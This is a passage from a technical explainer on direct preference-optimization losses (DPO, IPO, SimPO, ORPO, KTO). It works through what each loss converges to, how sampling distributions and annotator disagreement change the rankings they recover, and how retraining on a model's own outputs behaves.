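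Averaging log-probabilities over tokens also makes SimPO's target more extreme than it looks. Meng and colleagues used β = 2 and γ = 1 in one setup. With those values, a 60% preference between two 100-token responses gives the preferred one a target log-probability lead of 0.37 per token, or about 37 over the whole response, which makes it some 10^16 times as probable as the other. For the same preference, DPO with β = 0.1 would multiply the reference model's odds by 58. Yet Meng and colleagues measured a fairly small KL divergence from the starting model, which they attribute to small learning rates, varied data and the robustness of large models. Their trained policies were probably far from the minimum of the loss.

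The SimPO paper's experiments on the margin γ are consistent with this. As γ increased, accuracy on held-out pairs rose, but the win rate rose and then fell on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's responses against its own. The sign of SimPO's one-pair target is the same for every γ, so the gain in accuracy must come from finite data, unfinished training or the limits of the model, where margins can matter, rather than from a better target.

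### ORPO has two targets

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, began with a problem in ordinary fine-tuning. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on only the chosen responses from a dialogue dataset, and the log-probability of the rejected responses rose as well. Their remedy was to add a penalty to the usual likelihood loss:

−log P(chosen) − λ · log σ(log odds(chosen) − log odds(rejected)).

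P(y) is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in y. The odds are P(y)/(1 − P(y)), and λ weights the penalty.

Hong and colleagues derive the gradient of this loss but not its minimum. Consider the likelihood term first, and for the moment let it sum over tokens instead of averaging. It fits the policy to the distribution of chosen responses. A response y can enter a comparison in either position and must then beat its opponent, so the minimizer is

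π(y|x) = 2 · μ(y|x) · average win rate of y.

If μ produces A, B and C equally often, and their average win rates are 0.626, 0.533 and 0.341, the policy produces them 41.7%, 35.6% and 22.7% of the time. The likelihood term can at most double a response's share, and a response that loses two thirds of its comparisons still keeps two thirds of its share in μ. This helps to explain the finding that prompted ORPO, because a model that had rarely produced dialogue was moving toward a distribution that still contained most of the losing responses.

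Response length complicates this. Hong and colleagues average the likelihood loss over the tokens in a response, as does *RainbowPO* (2024). This weights each response by the inverse of its length, so the minimizer is proportional to μ times average win rate divided by |y|. If annotators choose a 100-token response and a 200-token response equally often, the policy should produce the shorter one twice as often. Code that averages over all the tokens in a large batch weights every token equally, which restores the simpler formula.

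On its own, the penalty is a logistic loss, so for a single pair it is minimized when the difference in log odds(P) equals the log-odds of η. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it would recover reward differences, on the unusual scale of a typical token's log odds. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur (2025)* multiplies log odds(P) by an adjustable β, so the difference at the minimum becomes the log-odds of η divided by β.

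The two targets can be very far apart. Suppose that μ produces a vast number of equally likely 100-token responses with an average log-probability of −1. Half are good and half are bad, 60% of annotators prefer a good one to a bad one, and within each half the choice is a coin toss. The likelihood term wants 55% good responses. The penalty wants a gap of 0.26 per token, or about 26 over the whole response, which leaves essentially no bad ones. The combined minimum depends on λ:

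| λ | Share of good responses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 56% |
| 0.25 | 57% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 5 | 91% |
| 10 | over 99.9% |

For their three largest models, Hong and colleagues set λ between 0.1 and 0.25. In this example, those weights give almost the same target as ordinary fine-tuning on chosen responses. But in their experiments with three smaller models and two datasets, a reward model preferred ORPO's outputs to those of ordinary fine-tuning in 69% to 84% of comparisons. Two policies with 55% and 57% good responses would split the comparisons nearly evenly. Either the example leaves out something important about how networks generalize from one rejected response to similar ones, or the penalty has most of its effect long before training converges.

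The penalty can even make the model's preference weaker than the annotators'. Suppose the only possible answers to a prompt are the single tokens "yes" and "no", the dataset always compares the two, and 90% of annotators prefer "yes". The likelihood term alone converges to 90% "yes". The penalty alone converges to 75%, because it fits the odds ratio between the two answers to the annotators' 9-to-1 split. At 75%, the odds are 3 for "yes" and 1/3 for "no", which gives a ratio of 9.

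Hong and colleagues chose odds over plain probabilities because they wanted milder discrimination against rejected responses. The discrimination is indeed milder at the loss's minimum. Log odds change 1/(1 − P) times as fast as log P, so a smaller gap in log P reaches the same target. When P is about 0.37, the gap is 63% as large as it would be with a probability ratio.

### KTO applies a threshold

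*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) trains on single responses, each labeled desirable or undesirable. Let s be log(π/π_ref) for a response. A desirable response adds λ_D · (1 − σ(β(s − z₀))) to the loss and an undesirable one adds λ_U · σ(β(s − z₀)), where λ_D and λ_U are weights. The reference point z₀ is a rough estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. It changes during training but is held constant when computing the gradient.

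Suppose that annotators label a response desirable with probability d. Its average loss is

d · λ_D + ((1 − d) · λ_U − d · λ_D) · σ(β(s − z₀)).

Ethayarajh and colleagues write the loss in this form, for a pair of responses, in one of their proofs, and the target follows in one more step. With z₀ fixed, the loss is linear in σ, so its minimum is at one end of σ's range. If d exceeds λ_U/(λ_D + λ_U), the loss keeps falling as s rises; otherwise, it keeps falling as s drops. With equal weights the threshold is one half, so KTO pushes s up without limit for a response that 51% of annotators approve of, just as it does for one that 99% approve of.

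Most preference datasets consist of pairs, and Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair into a desirable response and an undesirable one. The probability d is then the response's average win rate, so whether KTO raises or lowers the response's probability depends on μ. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 4, 3 and 0. B's average win rate is 57% if the dataset contains the three equally often, 84% if C makes up 80% of it, and 44% if A and B make up 45% each. KTO raises B's probability in the first two cases and lowers it in the third, although the annotators' preferences are the same in all three. If annotators instead labeled responses individually, d is the share of them who approve of the response, so every response to a prompt could be above the threshold.

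Probabilities must sum to one, so responses above the threshold can't all rise forever. Take the example with win rates of 0.626 for A, 0.533 for B and 0.341 for C. If the three responses are equally likely under the reference model and equally common in the dataset, and β = 0.1, KTO settles at about 79% A, 21% B and no C. KTO preserves some of the order among the good responses because they compete for probability and A has the higher win rate.

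The threshold also explains how KTO can work well on unbalanced data. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting the weights so that λ_D times the number of desirable examples is between 1 and 1.5 times λ_U times the number of undesirable ones. At the lower end, the threshold equals the overall share of desirable examples, so KTO raises a response if annotators approve of it more often than average. When Ethayarajh and colleagues randomly discarded 90% of the desirable examples and raised λ_D to 13.33, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO still outperformed its DPO counterpart. Discarding examples multiplied each response's odds of a desirable label by 0.1, and the larger weight multiplied those odds by 13.33, so the threshold was still about 43% in terms of the original win rates.

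### Prospect theory and the majority

Ethayarajh and colleagues instead explain KTO with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value uncertain outcomes relative to a reference point. In this theory, people feel losses more keenly than gains (2.25 times as keenly for the median person in a 1992 experiment with money), and each further step away from the reference point matters less. KTO replaces Kahneman and Tversky's power curve with the logistic function, which is easier to optimize, and uses λ_D and λ_U to control loss aversion. On this account, KTO maximizes the utility that people get from a model's outputs, while DPO maximizes the likelihood of their stated preferences.

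The psychology affects the target less than this suggests. Any bounded, increasing curve with the logistic function's symmetry would give the same threshold. Loss aversion moves the threshold. Unless responses compete for probability, β and z₀ affect only how quickly the loss levels off. None of the paper's experiments measured annotators' utilities, and Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that people almost certainly judge text by a different curve from the one for monetary gambles.

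The shape of the curve matters a great deal in training, however. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested a variant that replaces σ with log σ. Setting its derivative to zero shows that, with equal weights, β(s − z₀) converges to the log-odds of d, so this variant captures how strongly annotators approve as well as whether they do. With it, accuracy fell from 53.5% to 42.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 52.6% to 43.2% on the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. A variant with a straight line in place of σ has no minimum, and its accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard fell to 6.1%. These results cover one base model and one dataset, but they are evidence against assuming that a more informative target makes a better model. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that KTO gains from ignoring examples whose scores are far from z₀, many of which may be mislabeled. That advantage concerns training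 on imperfect data more than the target itself.

A theorem in the KTO paper covers contradictory preferences between two responses, where most annotators prefer A to B. If the reference model favours B strongly enough, the best DPO policy still produces B more often, whereas a KTO update with equal weights always raises the probability of A relative to B. With a 60–40 split and β = 0.1, DPO leaves B ahead whenever the reference model favours it by more than 58 to 1. This ratio corresponds to a difference of about 4 in total log-probability, which is easy to exceed with long responses.

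Whether this counts in KTO's favour depends on what the developer wants. DPO's policy may still produce B more often, but its change from the reference model reflects the 60–40 split. KTO converges to the same policy for a 60–40 split as for a 99–1 split. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that siding with the majority like this conflicts with many theories of fairness. The theorem also requires that there be only two responses. In the dataset dominated by A and B, 95% of annotators prefer B to C, but B's average win rate is below one half, so KTO lowers the probability of both B and C.

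### Six losses side by side

Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe all these methods as special cases of one objective that applies a curve to the gap h between two responses. DPO, IPO and the hinge loss on h have that form. But SimPO uses a different gap, ORPO adds a term for the chosen response alone, and KTO has no pairs, so changing DPO's curve cannot produce any of the three.

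Benchmarks also don't rank the losses by how much information their targets keep. Meng and colleagues tuned all six and compared them in four setups on AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for response length. SimPO came first and DPO second every time, but the order of the rest changed between setups. IPO, whose target preserves the ranking under the Bradley–Terry model, came third in one setup and last in another. SimPO's lead is also hard to attribute to its target, because it differs from DPO in three ways. In one setup, removing one of these differences, the margin, lowered SimPO's win rate from 21.5% to 16.8%, compared with 15.1% for DPO. In another, where SimPO led DPO by 5.3 points, the same change lowered its win rate by only 1.2 points.

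The table assumes unlimited data and a policy that can represent any distribution. "Reward" and "order" also assume that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model. "Order" further assumes that the two responses in each comparison are sampled independently from μ.

| Loss | Data needed | Target | What it keeps | Does a reference model enter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | Log-odds of η, divided by β | Reward | Yes |
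| IPO | Pairs | Average win rate, divided by β | Order, with spacing that depends on μ | Yes |
| Hinge (SLiC) | Pairs, plus target texts in SLiC-HF | A fixed lead for the majority's choice | Verdict on each separate pair | Yes when applied to h, no in SLiC-HF's hinge |
| SimPO | Pairs | Inflated log-odds, as a gap in log-probability per token | Order, by likelihood per token | No |
| ORPO | Pairs | A compromise, set by λ, between the distribution of chosen responses and the log-odds of η | No single quantity; for small λ, roughly μ times average win rate | No |
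| KTO | Single labelled responses | Up or down, depending on whether the chance of a desirable label exceeds λ_U/(λ_D + λ_U) | Verdict on each response | Yes |

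## What is recovered when preferences do not fit a single reward?

DPO recovers rewards, and IPO recovers their order, only if annotators' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model. Often they won't, because different annotators may apply different rewards, and a single annotator may judge one pair on accuracy and the next on tone. Each loss still has a minimum in such cases, but no policy can reproduce all of the preference probabilities.

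Suppose that, among three responses, 60% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 95% prefer B to C. The majorities rank A first, B second and C third, without a cycle. A is the *Condorcet winner*, the response that a majority prefers to every other response. But no reward fits these numbers under the Bradley–Terry model. In that model, the odds that A beats C equal the odds that A beats B times the odds that B beats C, which is 1.5 × 19 = 28.5 to 1. A would therefore beat C 97% of the time, but here it does so only 60% of the time.

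### The majority's favourite comes second

If the dataset draws A, B and C equally often, their average win rates are 0.567, 0.617 and 0.317. IPO's scores follow average win rates, so IPO ranks B first.

DPO also puts B first. With C's implicit reward set to 0, the fitted rewards are about 1.13 for A and 1.35 for B. The fitted policy therefore predicts that 44% of annotators prefer A to B, when 60% do. DPO is consistent for the majority's choice when it can set the gap for each pair freely, but a policy has only one score per response, and here that restriction makes DPO rank B above A even though most annotators prefer A.

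With β = 0.1 and a reference model that produces the three responses equally often, IPO's policy produces B 60% of the time and A 37% of the time. DPO's policy produces B 90% of the time and A 10%. (The hinge loss is no help: it ties A with B, both 1/β ahead of C.)

### Why DPO's order follows the average win rate

DPO has no closed formula for its scores, but the equations that they satisfy are simple. As with IPO, the pulls on each response cancel at the minimum. DPO's pull on a pair is proportional to the policy's predicted probability minus η, so for each response y

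average of σ(βs(y) − βs(y′)) = average of η(y,y′),

where both averages run over opponents y′ from μ. The right side is the average win rate of y. The left side is the average win rate that the policy predicts for y. So DPO predicts every response's average win rate exactly, even when it gets every pair wrong. For A, the predictions are 50% against itself, 44% against B and 76% against C, which average 56.7%, just as the true figures of 50%, 60% and 60% do.

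Let G(t) be the average of σ(t − βs(y′)) over opponents y′. G is the same function for every response, and it increases with t. By the equation, G(βs(y)) equals the average win rate of y, so a response with a higher win rate must have a higher score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves this result, adapting an earlier one about reward models.

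DPO and IPO therefore rank responses identically by implicit reward whenever they share a sampling distribution, whether or not any reward fits the preferences. They differ only in the spacing between those rewards. DPO's log-odds distinguish it from IPO on a single pair, but they don't change the order when each response must have one score.

The argument holds only if both responses in a comparison are drawn independently from the same μ. If a dataset compares A mostly with C and B mostly with A, then A and B are compared with different responses, so G is no longer the same function for both, and a higher win rate doesn't guarantee a higher score.

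### A measure of the misfit

Wills and colleagues measure how far preferences are from fitting any reward by adding the log-odds around a loop of three responses (A over B, B over C, then C over A). As with the gaps between scores, the sum is zero around every loop exactly when some reward fits the preferences under the Bradley–Terry model. Here the sum is 0.41 + 2.94 − 0.41 = 2.94, even though the majority preferences do not form a cycle.

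Their overall measure, *triangle-curl*, is the average square of this sum over three responses drawn independently from μ. If the three responses have equal shares, the draws are all different with probability 2/9, so triangle-curl is 2.94² × 2/9, or about 1.93.

Triangle-curl limits how low DPO's loss can go. Suppose the policy can represent any scores. Then the smallest excess loss it can reach is at most

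triangle-curl / 24.

If every true and fitted probability also lies between δ and 1 − δ, it is at least

δ² · triangle-curl / 6.

The upper bound comes from scoring each response by its average log-odds against opponents drawn from μ, which minimizes the mean squared error in the gaps between scores. In the example, these scores spread the 2.94 evenly over the three pairs, so each gap is off by 0.98. In general, the mean squared error is a third of triangle-curl. The logistic loss has a second derivative of at most ¼, so an error of e in a gap adds at most e²/8 to the loss, and the upper bound is therefore 1/24 of triangle-curl. For the lower bound, the second derivative is at least δ², so the same error adds at least δ²e²/2.

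In the example, the true value is 0.046 and the upper bound is 0.080. The lower bound is only 0.0008, because the 95% preference forces δ below 0.05. The lower bound therefore shows that some error must remain, but gives little idea of how much.

A larger model cannot remove this error. In the bound that Wills and colleagues give for neural networks, the term for limited capacity shrinks toward zero as the network grows, but the term for preferences that fit no reward stays at triangle-curl divided by 24. Any network that gives each response one score, whatever its size, produces score differences that sum to zero around every loop. A separate model that reads both responses together and predicts the vote could fit the data, but a policy can't because it assigns each response a single probability.

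A small excess loss also does not determine how a policy ranks the responses. A policy that placed A slightly above B would get all three verdicts right and agree with annotators in 72% of comparisons between different responses, with an excess loss of about 0.048. The policy that minimizes the loss has an excess loss of 0.046 but agrees with them in only 65%.

Triangle-curl also does not predict whether a loss recovers the majority's ranking. In the earlier variant where annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 70% and A to C 90%, the sum around the loop is −0.94, so no reward fits. DPO and IPO still rank A, B and C in the majority's order under any sampling distribution.

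### Data that fit a reward by construction

Pukdee and colleagues prove that a single reward always fits if, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently from two distributions. The reward of a response is then the log of the ratio of its probability under the chosen distribution to its probability under the rejected one. A developer produces such data by labeling a strong model's responses as chosen and a weak model's as rejected, without anyone comparing them.

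The reward fits exactly, but it now describes how two models differ rather than anyone's preferences. Suppose the strong model produces A, B and C 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and the weak model produces them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. The rewards are log 3, 0 and log 0.2. If the weak model is also the reference model and β = 1, DPO multiplies the weak model's probabilities by 3, 1 and 0.2, which reproduces the strong model's.

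Pukdee and colleagues suggest using independence between the chosen and rejected responses as a diagnostic. If the chosen response is an edited version of the rejected one, for example, the two are strongly dependent and the Bradley–Terry model may not fit. This is a useful warning about edited pairs, but a formal test of independence would give too many false alarms. When annotators pick the winner of each pair, a good rejected response makes it more likely that the chosen one was better still. The two are then dependent even if annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, so independence is sufficient for a reward to fit but not necessary.

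### The share of a third response

Since no scores fit A, B and C exactly, DPO has to choose where to be wrong, and the sampling distribution makes that choice. When the opponent is A or B, A's win rate is 10 points higher than B's. When the opponent is C, it is 35 points lower. A's average win rate therefore exceeds B's by

0.1 − 0.45 × (share of C in μ),

so A comes first if C makes up less than 22% of the sampled responses, and B comes first if it makes up more. The relative shares of A and B don't matter.

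Suppose that the annotators' preferences stay the same, but μ now produces A, B and C 10%, 80% and 10% of the time. The average win rates become 0.590, 0.535 and 0.130, and A passes B under both losses. DPO's fitted values become about 2.54, 2.30 and 0.

| Pair | Annotators | DPO, equal shares | DPO, B at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 44% | 56% |
| A over C | 60% | 76% | 93% |
| B over C | 95% | 79% | 91% |

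DPO most closely fits the pairs that the dataset compares most often. With equal shares, all three predictions are off by about 16 points. When B's share is 80%, the dataset compares A with B and B with C each eight times as often as A with C. The predictions for those two pairs are then off by only 4 points, while the prediction for A and C is off by 33.

Chen and colleagues prove that this dependence disappears only under the Bradley–Terry model. If DPO converged to the same scores for every μ, those scores would have to reproduce the preference probability for any pair of responses, because some μ almost always produces one of those two. The scores would therefore reproduce all the probabilities, which means that a reward fits. When no reward fits, more data from the same μ makes DPO's estimate more precise, but the estimate still depends on μ.

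It is debatable whether ranking B first is a mistake. A beats each of the others, but B wins more often against a mix of responses, and a developer whose model will compete with responses like those in μ may reasonably prefer B. However, that mix is usually accidental. C's share of a public dataset depends on which models happened to supply the responses, and that share determines whether A or B ranks first, even though nobody wants C. A developer who wants to optimize average win rate should at least choose the opponents deliberately.

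Shirali and colleagues give an example in which a much smaller change is enough. Raising one response's share from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two. But annotators split 50.2% to 49.8% between those two, so even a slight change could reverse their order.

Shirali and colleagues also look for the effect in real opinions, using a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four possible answers as responses and calculated each one's average win rate. When all four were sampled equally often, the third answer on the scale from "very likely" to "not at all likely" had the highest win rate. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability between answers gave a different answer the highest win rate. They report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys. But nobody in these surveys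 compared one answer with another. The researchers calculated the win rates from rewards they had estimated for three political groups under an assumed model of choice. The results are evidence that plausible opinions can produce the effect, but they don't measure it in preference data.

### Choosing the sampling distribution

Chen and colleagues show that no fixed sampling distribution makes IPO always rank the Condorcet winner first. For any μ that can produce every response, they construct preferences under which the winner comes second. As in the example of A, B and C, the winner narrowly beats both rivals, and one rival beats the other by a wide margin. The same failure occurs if the weakest response is rarer, but only when the winner's margins are narrower. If C's share is 10%, B regains first place once A's two majorities fall from 60% to 54%.

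If μ can depend on the preferences, however, some choice of μ always ranks the Condorcet winner first. One such μ produces the winner itself almost every time. The winner then wins about half of its comparisons, because it draws with itself, while every rival wins fewer than half. When there is no Condorcet winner, a similar result holds for the *Smith set*, the smallest group of responses whose members each beat every response outside it. Chen and colleagues prove that some μ gives every member of this set a higher score than any other response.

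Sampling the winner to discover the winner is circular. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating the preferences first and leave the procedure to future work. They also note that good models already produce better responses more often than a uniform sampler would, which pushes μ in the right direction. For A, B and C, that would be enough if the model produced C less than 22% of the time.

Getting the whole ranking right is harder, and sometimes no sampling distribution can do it. Take four responses with these majorities:

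| Winner | Loser | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| D | E | 55% |
| D | F | 62% |
| D | G | 55% |
| E | F | 70% |
| E | G | 62% |
| F | G | 55% |

Majorities rank the four in the order D, E, F, G. But against each of the four as an opponent, the win rates of D and F add up to less than those of E and G. Against E, for instance, D and F win 55% and 30%, a total of 85, while E and G win 50% and 38%, a total of 88. The same holds for any average over opponents, so no such average can place both D above E and F above G, as the majorities do.

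No choice of μ reverses the order if preferences strengthen along the ranking, the earlier condition that Chen and colleagues call *strong transitivity*. A higher-ranked response then does at least as well against every opponent, and so at least as well on average. The variant with preferences of 60%, 70% and 90% satisfies this condition, but the main example violates it because annotators prefer B to C far more strongly than they prefer A to C.

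IPO has other reassuring properties under any sampling distribution. If more annotators come to prefer one response to another and nothing else changes, the policy's odds of producing the first rather than the second never fall. If two sampling distributions lead to the same policy, any mixture of them does too.

Chen and colleagues prove these ranking theorems for IPO. The limits on what sampling can achieve and the guarantee under strong transitivity also apply to DPO, because DPO and IPO rank responses in the same order when both use the same μ.

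### Retraining on the model's own responses

Sampling from a good model suggests a natural next step: train the model, collect comparisons between its new responses, and train again. The policy then helps to determine μ, and often the reference model as well. Chen and colleagues describe this loop with two numbers. A share λ of the sampled responses comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. The reference model is a blend, with weight α on the current policy's log-probabilities and 1 − α on the original reference model's. For IPO, the gap in log-probability between two responses after each round is

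α · (current gap) + (1 − α) · (original reference's gap) + (difference in average win rate) / β.

With only two responses and a 60–40 split, the difference in average win rate is 0.1 however the responses are sampled. Suppose β = 0.1 and the original reference model produces both equally often. Each round then adds 1 to whatever log-odds gap carries over from the previous round. If α = 0, nothing carries over, so the gap is 1 after every round and the policy produces the preferred response 73% of the time. If α = 0.9, nine tenths of the gap carries over, so it approaches 10, or odds of about 22,000 to 1. If α = 1, the gap grows by 1 every round without limit. In the last two cases, repeated training makes the policy produce the preferred response almost every time, although the annotators' preferences have not changed.

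Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for more responses. Under strong transitivity, if α = 1 and the top response does strictly better than the second against at least one opponent, the policy eventually produces only the top response. If α is below 1, every response keeps some probability, but the policy can still come arbitrarily close to this collapse as α approaches 1 or β approaches 0. A more diverse original reference model does not fundamentally prevent the collapse.

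Cycles cause a different problem. Suppose a majority of ½ + a prefers A to B, an equal majority prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. If the policy produces all three equally often, each wins half its comparisons and nothing changes. But if it produces slightly too much A, then C, which beats A, gains in win rate and the next round produces more C. That helps B, which in turn helps A. With large enough steps the policy overshoots each time and never settles. If the original reference model and the fixed source also produce the three equally often, IPO's balanced policy is unstable whenever

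α² + λ²a² / (3β²) > 1.

When β = 0.1 and all responses come from the current policy, this requires majorities above 67% if the reference model is fixed. Majorities above 58% are enough with α = 0.9, and any majority is enough with α = 1. For DPO, the second term is 16 times as large, so the threshold with a fixed reference model is 54% instead of 67%. The factor of 16 comes from the relation between the two losses near an even split, where the log-odds are about 4(η − ½).

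Raising β, mixing in responses from a fixed source and keeping the original reference model all make the loop more stable. Chen and colleagues give conditions that guarantee convergence, but they are very conservative. Even if each response tied with every other response except one, where the preference was clear, their condition for IPO at β = 0.1 with a fixed reference model would allow at most 40% of the data to come from the current policy.

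The theory was tested on real preference data from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The test used 7,497 prompts with four responses each. For every pair of responses, one of the five attributes was picked at random, and the logistic function was applied to the difference in scores on that attribute to give a preference probability. Of the resulting sets of preferences, 4,924 were strongly transitive and 118 contained a cycle.

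These counts are weak evidence of how often annotators' preferences form cycles, because all of the misfit comes from switching attributes at random. If Chen and colleagues had used the same attribute for all of a prompt's pairs, every set would have followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. They also excluded the remaining 2,455 sets, about a third of the total, which have neither a cycle nor strong transitivity. The example of A, B and C belongs to this class, in which sampling can change the ranking even though the majority preferences contain no cycle.

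For the sets they kept, they calculated 3,000 rounds of the loop without training a language model. With cyclic preferences, IPO's oscillations grew on average as α rose or β fell, though their size varied widely between sets. With strongly transitive preferences, the same changes moved the policy toward a single response. DPO behaved similarly, except that α had little effect on the size of its oscillations. When they replaced each exact probability with the result of five simulated votes, the general pattern remained in the examples they examined, but the timing and size of the oscillations varied between repetitions.

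Chen and colleagues' theory broadly describes a larger share λ of responses from the current policy as also pushing toward collapse. But when preferences were strongly transitive, raising λ left the final policies slightly more diverse under both IPO and DPO.

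## Whose preference is estimated when annotators disagree?

Suppose 60% of annotators value response A over response B by 2, and the other 40% value B over A by 10. Each person follows the Bradley–Terry model with their own rewards. Members of the first group choose A 88% of the time and members of the second almost never do, so A wins

0.6 · σ(2) + 0.4 · σ(−10) ≈ 0.53

of all comparisons. If the dataset compares only these two responses, DPO and IPO both rank A first. The average reward favours B by 0.4 · 10 − 0.6 · 2 = 2.8. At β = 1, DPO raises the odds of A against B by 12% relative to the reference model, whereas the best policy for the average reward would divide them by 16.

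A would keep its majority even if the second group preferred B more strongly. If that group's reward for B exceeded its reward for A by only 3, A and B would have the same average reward, and the group would already choose B 95% of the time. Widening the gap beyond 3 could lower A's share of the vote only from 54.7% to 52.8%.

More data does not help either. If every annotator valued A over B by 0.114, A would also win 53% of comparisons. With one vote from each anonymous person, the two populations produce identical data, yet the average reward favours A in this one and B in the other. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that no method can always recover the order of average rewards from such votes. The proof covers people who always choose the response they value more, and Shirali and colleagues extend it to any continuous model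 of choice.

### Consistent people, inconsistent totals

With two responses, some reward always fits the pooled votes. With three, there may be no such reward, even if every annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. For example, suppose both groups place a third response C halfway between A and B. The first group's rewards for A, C and B are 2, 1 and 0, and the second group's are 0, 5 and 10. In the pooled data, A beats B 53% of the time, B beats C 56% of the time, and C beats A 56% of the time. No single reward fits these majorities because they form a cycle.

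If the three responses appear equally often in the dataset, their average win rates are 51% for B, 50% for C and 49% for A. DPO then ranks B above A. This ranking agrees with the average reward, but only because C is in the dataset.

Such a conflict arises for a reward model only if the model can distinguish the responses involved. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's excess loss into two parts. *Embedding loss* arises when the model's internal representation merges responses that annotators treat differently. *Agreement cost* arises when no reward function fits the comparisons between responses that the model still distinguishes. A richer representation reduces embedding loss but can increase agreement cost. A similar split holds for DPO.

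In the paper's example, two thirds of annotators prefer response A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the representation merges two of the responses, the merged pair ties with the third, so the agreement cost is zero and the embedding loss is 0.038. If it separates all three, the embedding loss is zero and the agreement cost is 0.038.

The total is the same in both cases, and in general a richer representation need not increase it. A model that distinguishes more responses can still give them the same scores as a coarser model would, so with unlimited data and exact fitting, its lowest excess loss cannot be higher. In experiments on synthetic data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total at an intermediate number of dimensions. That pattern must have another cause, such as inexact fitting or representations that do not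 refine one another.

### Percentiles instead of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity. They also proved that reward models rank responses by average win rate, a result Shirali and colleagues later extended to DPO.

Another of their results is that if people always choose the response they value more, a response's average win rate equals its average percentile. Its percentile for one person is the share of sampled responses that the person values less, and this is averaged over people. The average win rate therefore doesn't measure how strongly people prefer a response. A response at someone's 90th percentile counts as 0.9 whether they like it slightly more than most others or depend on it.

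Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on pooled votes teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but deprives some low-income students of information they need to afford college.

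Ranking responses by average win rate gives the same order as ranking them by average reward if people's deviations from the average reward are independent across responses and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for each response. These conditions are plausible when disagreement is mostly idiosyncratic, but not when it divides people into groups with opposite interests.

Hidden context can also be the criterion that annotators applied. In the HH-RLHF dataset, people judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness judgments preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 52% of the prompts. The rate was 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness judgments and 25% for a model trained on both.

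They then trained a model to predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score, and ranked responses by the low end of that distribution, which penalizes responses on which the two criteria conflict. The rate fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model trained on both. They measured only which responses the reward models scored higher, and did not test what a chatbot trained on those rewards would write.

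### What information about annotators adds

Pooled votes reveal the average of σ(reward difference), which DPO treats as σ(average reward difference). Shirali and colleagues reduce the error by adding the next term that matters in a Taylor expansion, so the predicted vote becomes

σ(m) + ½ · σ″(m) · V,

where m is the average reward difference and V is its variance across annotators. Standard estimators cannot recover V from anonymous votes, but they can if each person labels two comparisons. When tastes differ, two votes by one person agree more often than votes by two strangers, and the excess agreement reveals the variance.

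In the two-group example, solving the corrected equation gives m = −1.3, which correctly puts B first, although the true value is −2.8. However, m = 0.65, which puts A first, fits almost as well. It predicts that A wins 52.7% of comparisons, and the actual figure is 52.8%. With finite data, the correction could therefore easily give the wrong answer when groups differ this sharply.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study what happens if each person compares the same pair repeatedly. Their aim is to rank whole language models by average utility. The number of repetitions must grow with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between two models, and that rate is also sufficient. One method that achieves it gives a person who chooses A in w of d comparisons the score

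H(w) − H(d − w), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

As d grows, the expected score approaches the person's true log-odds. In the two-group example, the average score favours A if each person makes at most seven comparisons and B if each makes more.

Eight answers from each person on the same pair is far more than most platforms collect. Aiyer and Shao cite a dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models, with about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, who rarely judged the same pair twice. The theory also treats repeated answers as independent, but a person who sees the same pair eight times will probably remember their first answer.

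### A consistent loss that discards most of the data

Suppose instead that annotators belong to a few known, equally common types, and that one person of each type labels every pair. Shirali and colleagues show that a direct loss can then converge to the best policy for the average reward. The loss applies DPO only to the pairs on which all types agree, with βh multiplied by the number of types.

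The logistic loss on unanimous votes recovers the average of the types' reward differences because σ(t)/σ(−t) = e^t. The probability that every type chooses A, divided by the probability that every type chooses B, is therefore e raised to the sum of those differences, and that sum is the average difference times the number of types.

In the two-group example, the population splits into five equal types, three that prefer A by 2 and two that prefer B by 10. Each pair needs five labels, one from each type, and all five agree on only about one pair in 590. When they agree, they choose B about 1.2 million (e^14) times as often as A. A modest dataset would therefore show that B is better, but measuring the gap of 2.8 would require an enormous one.

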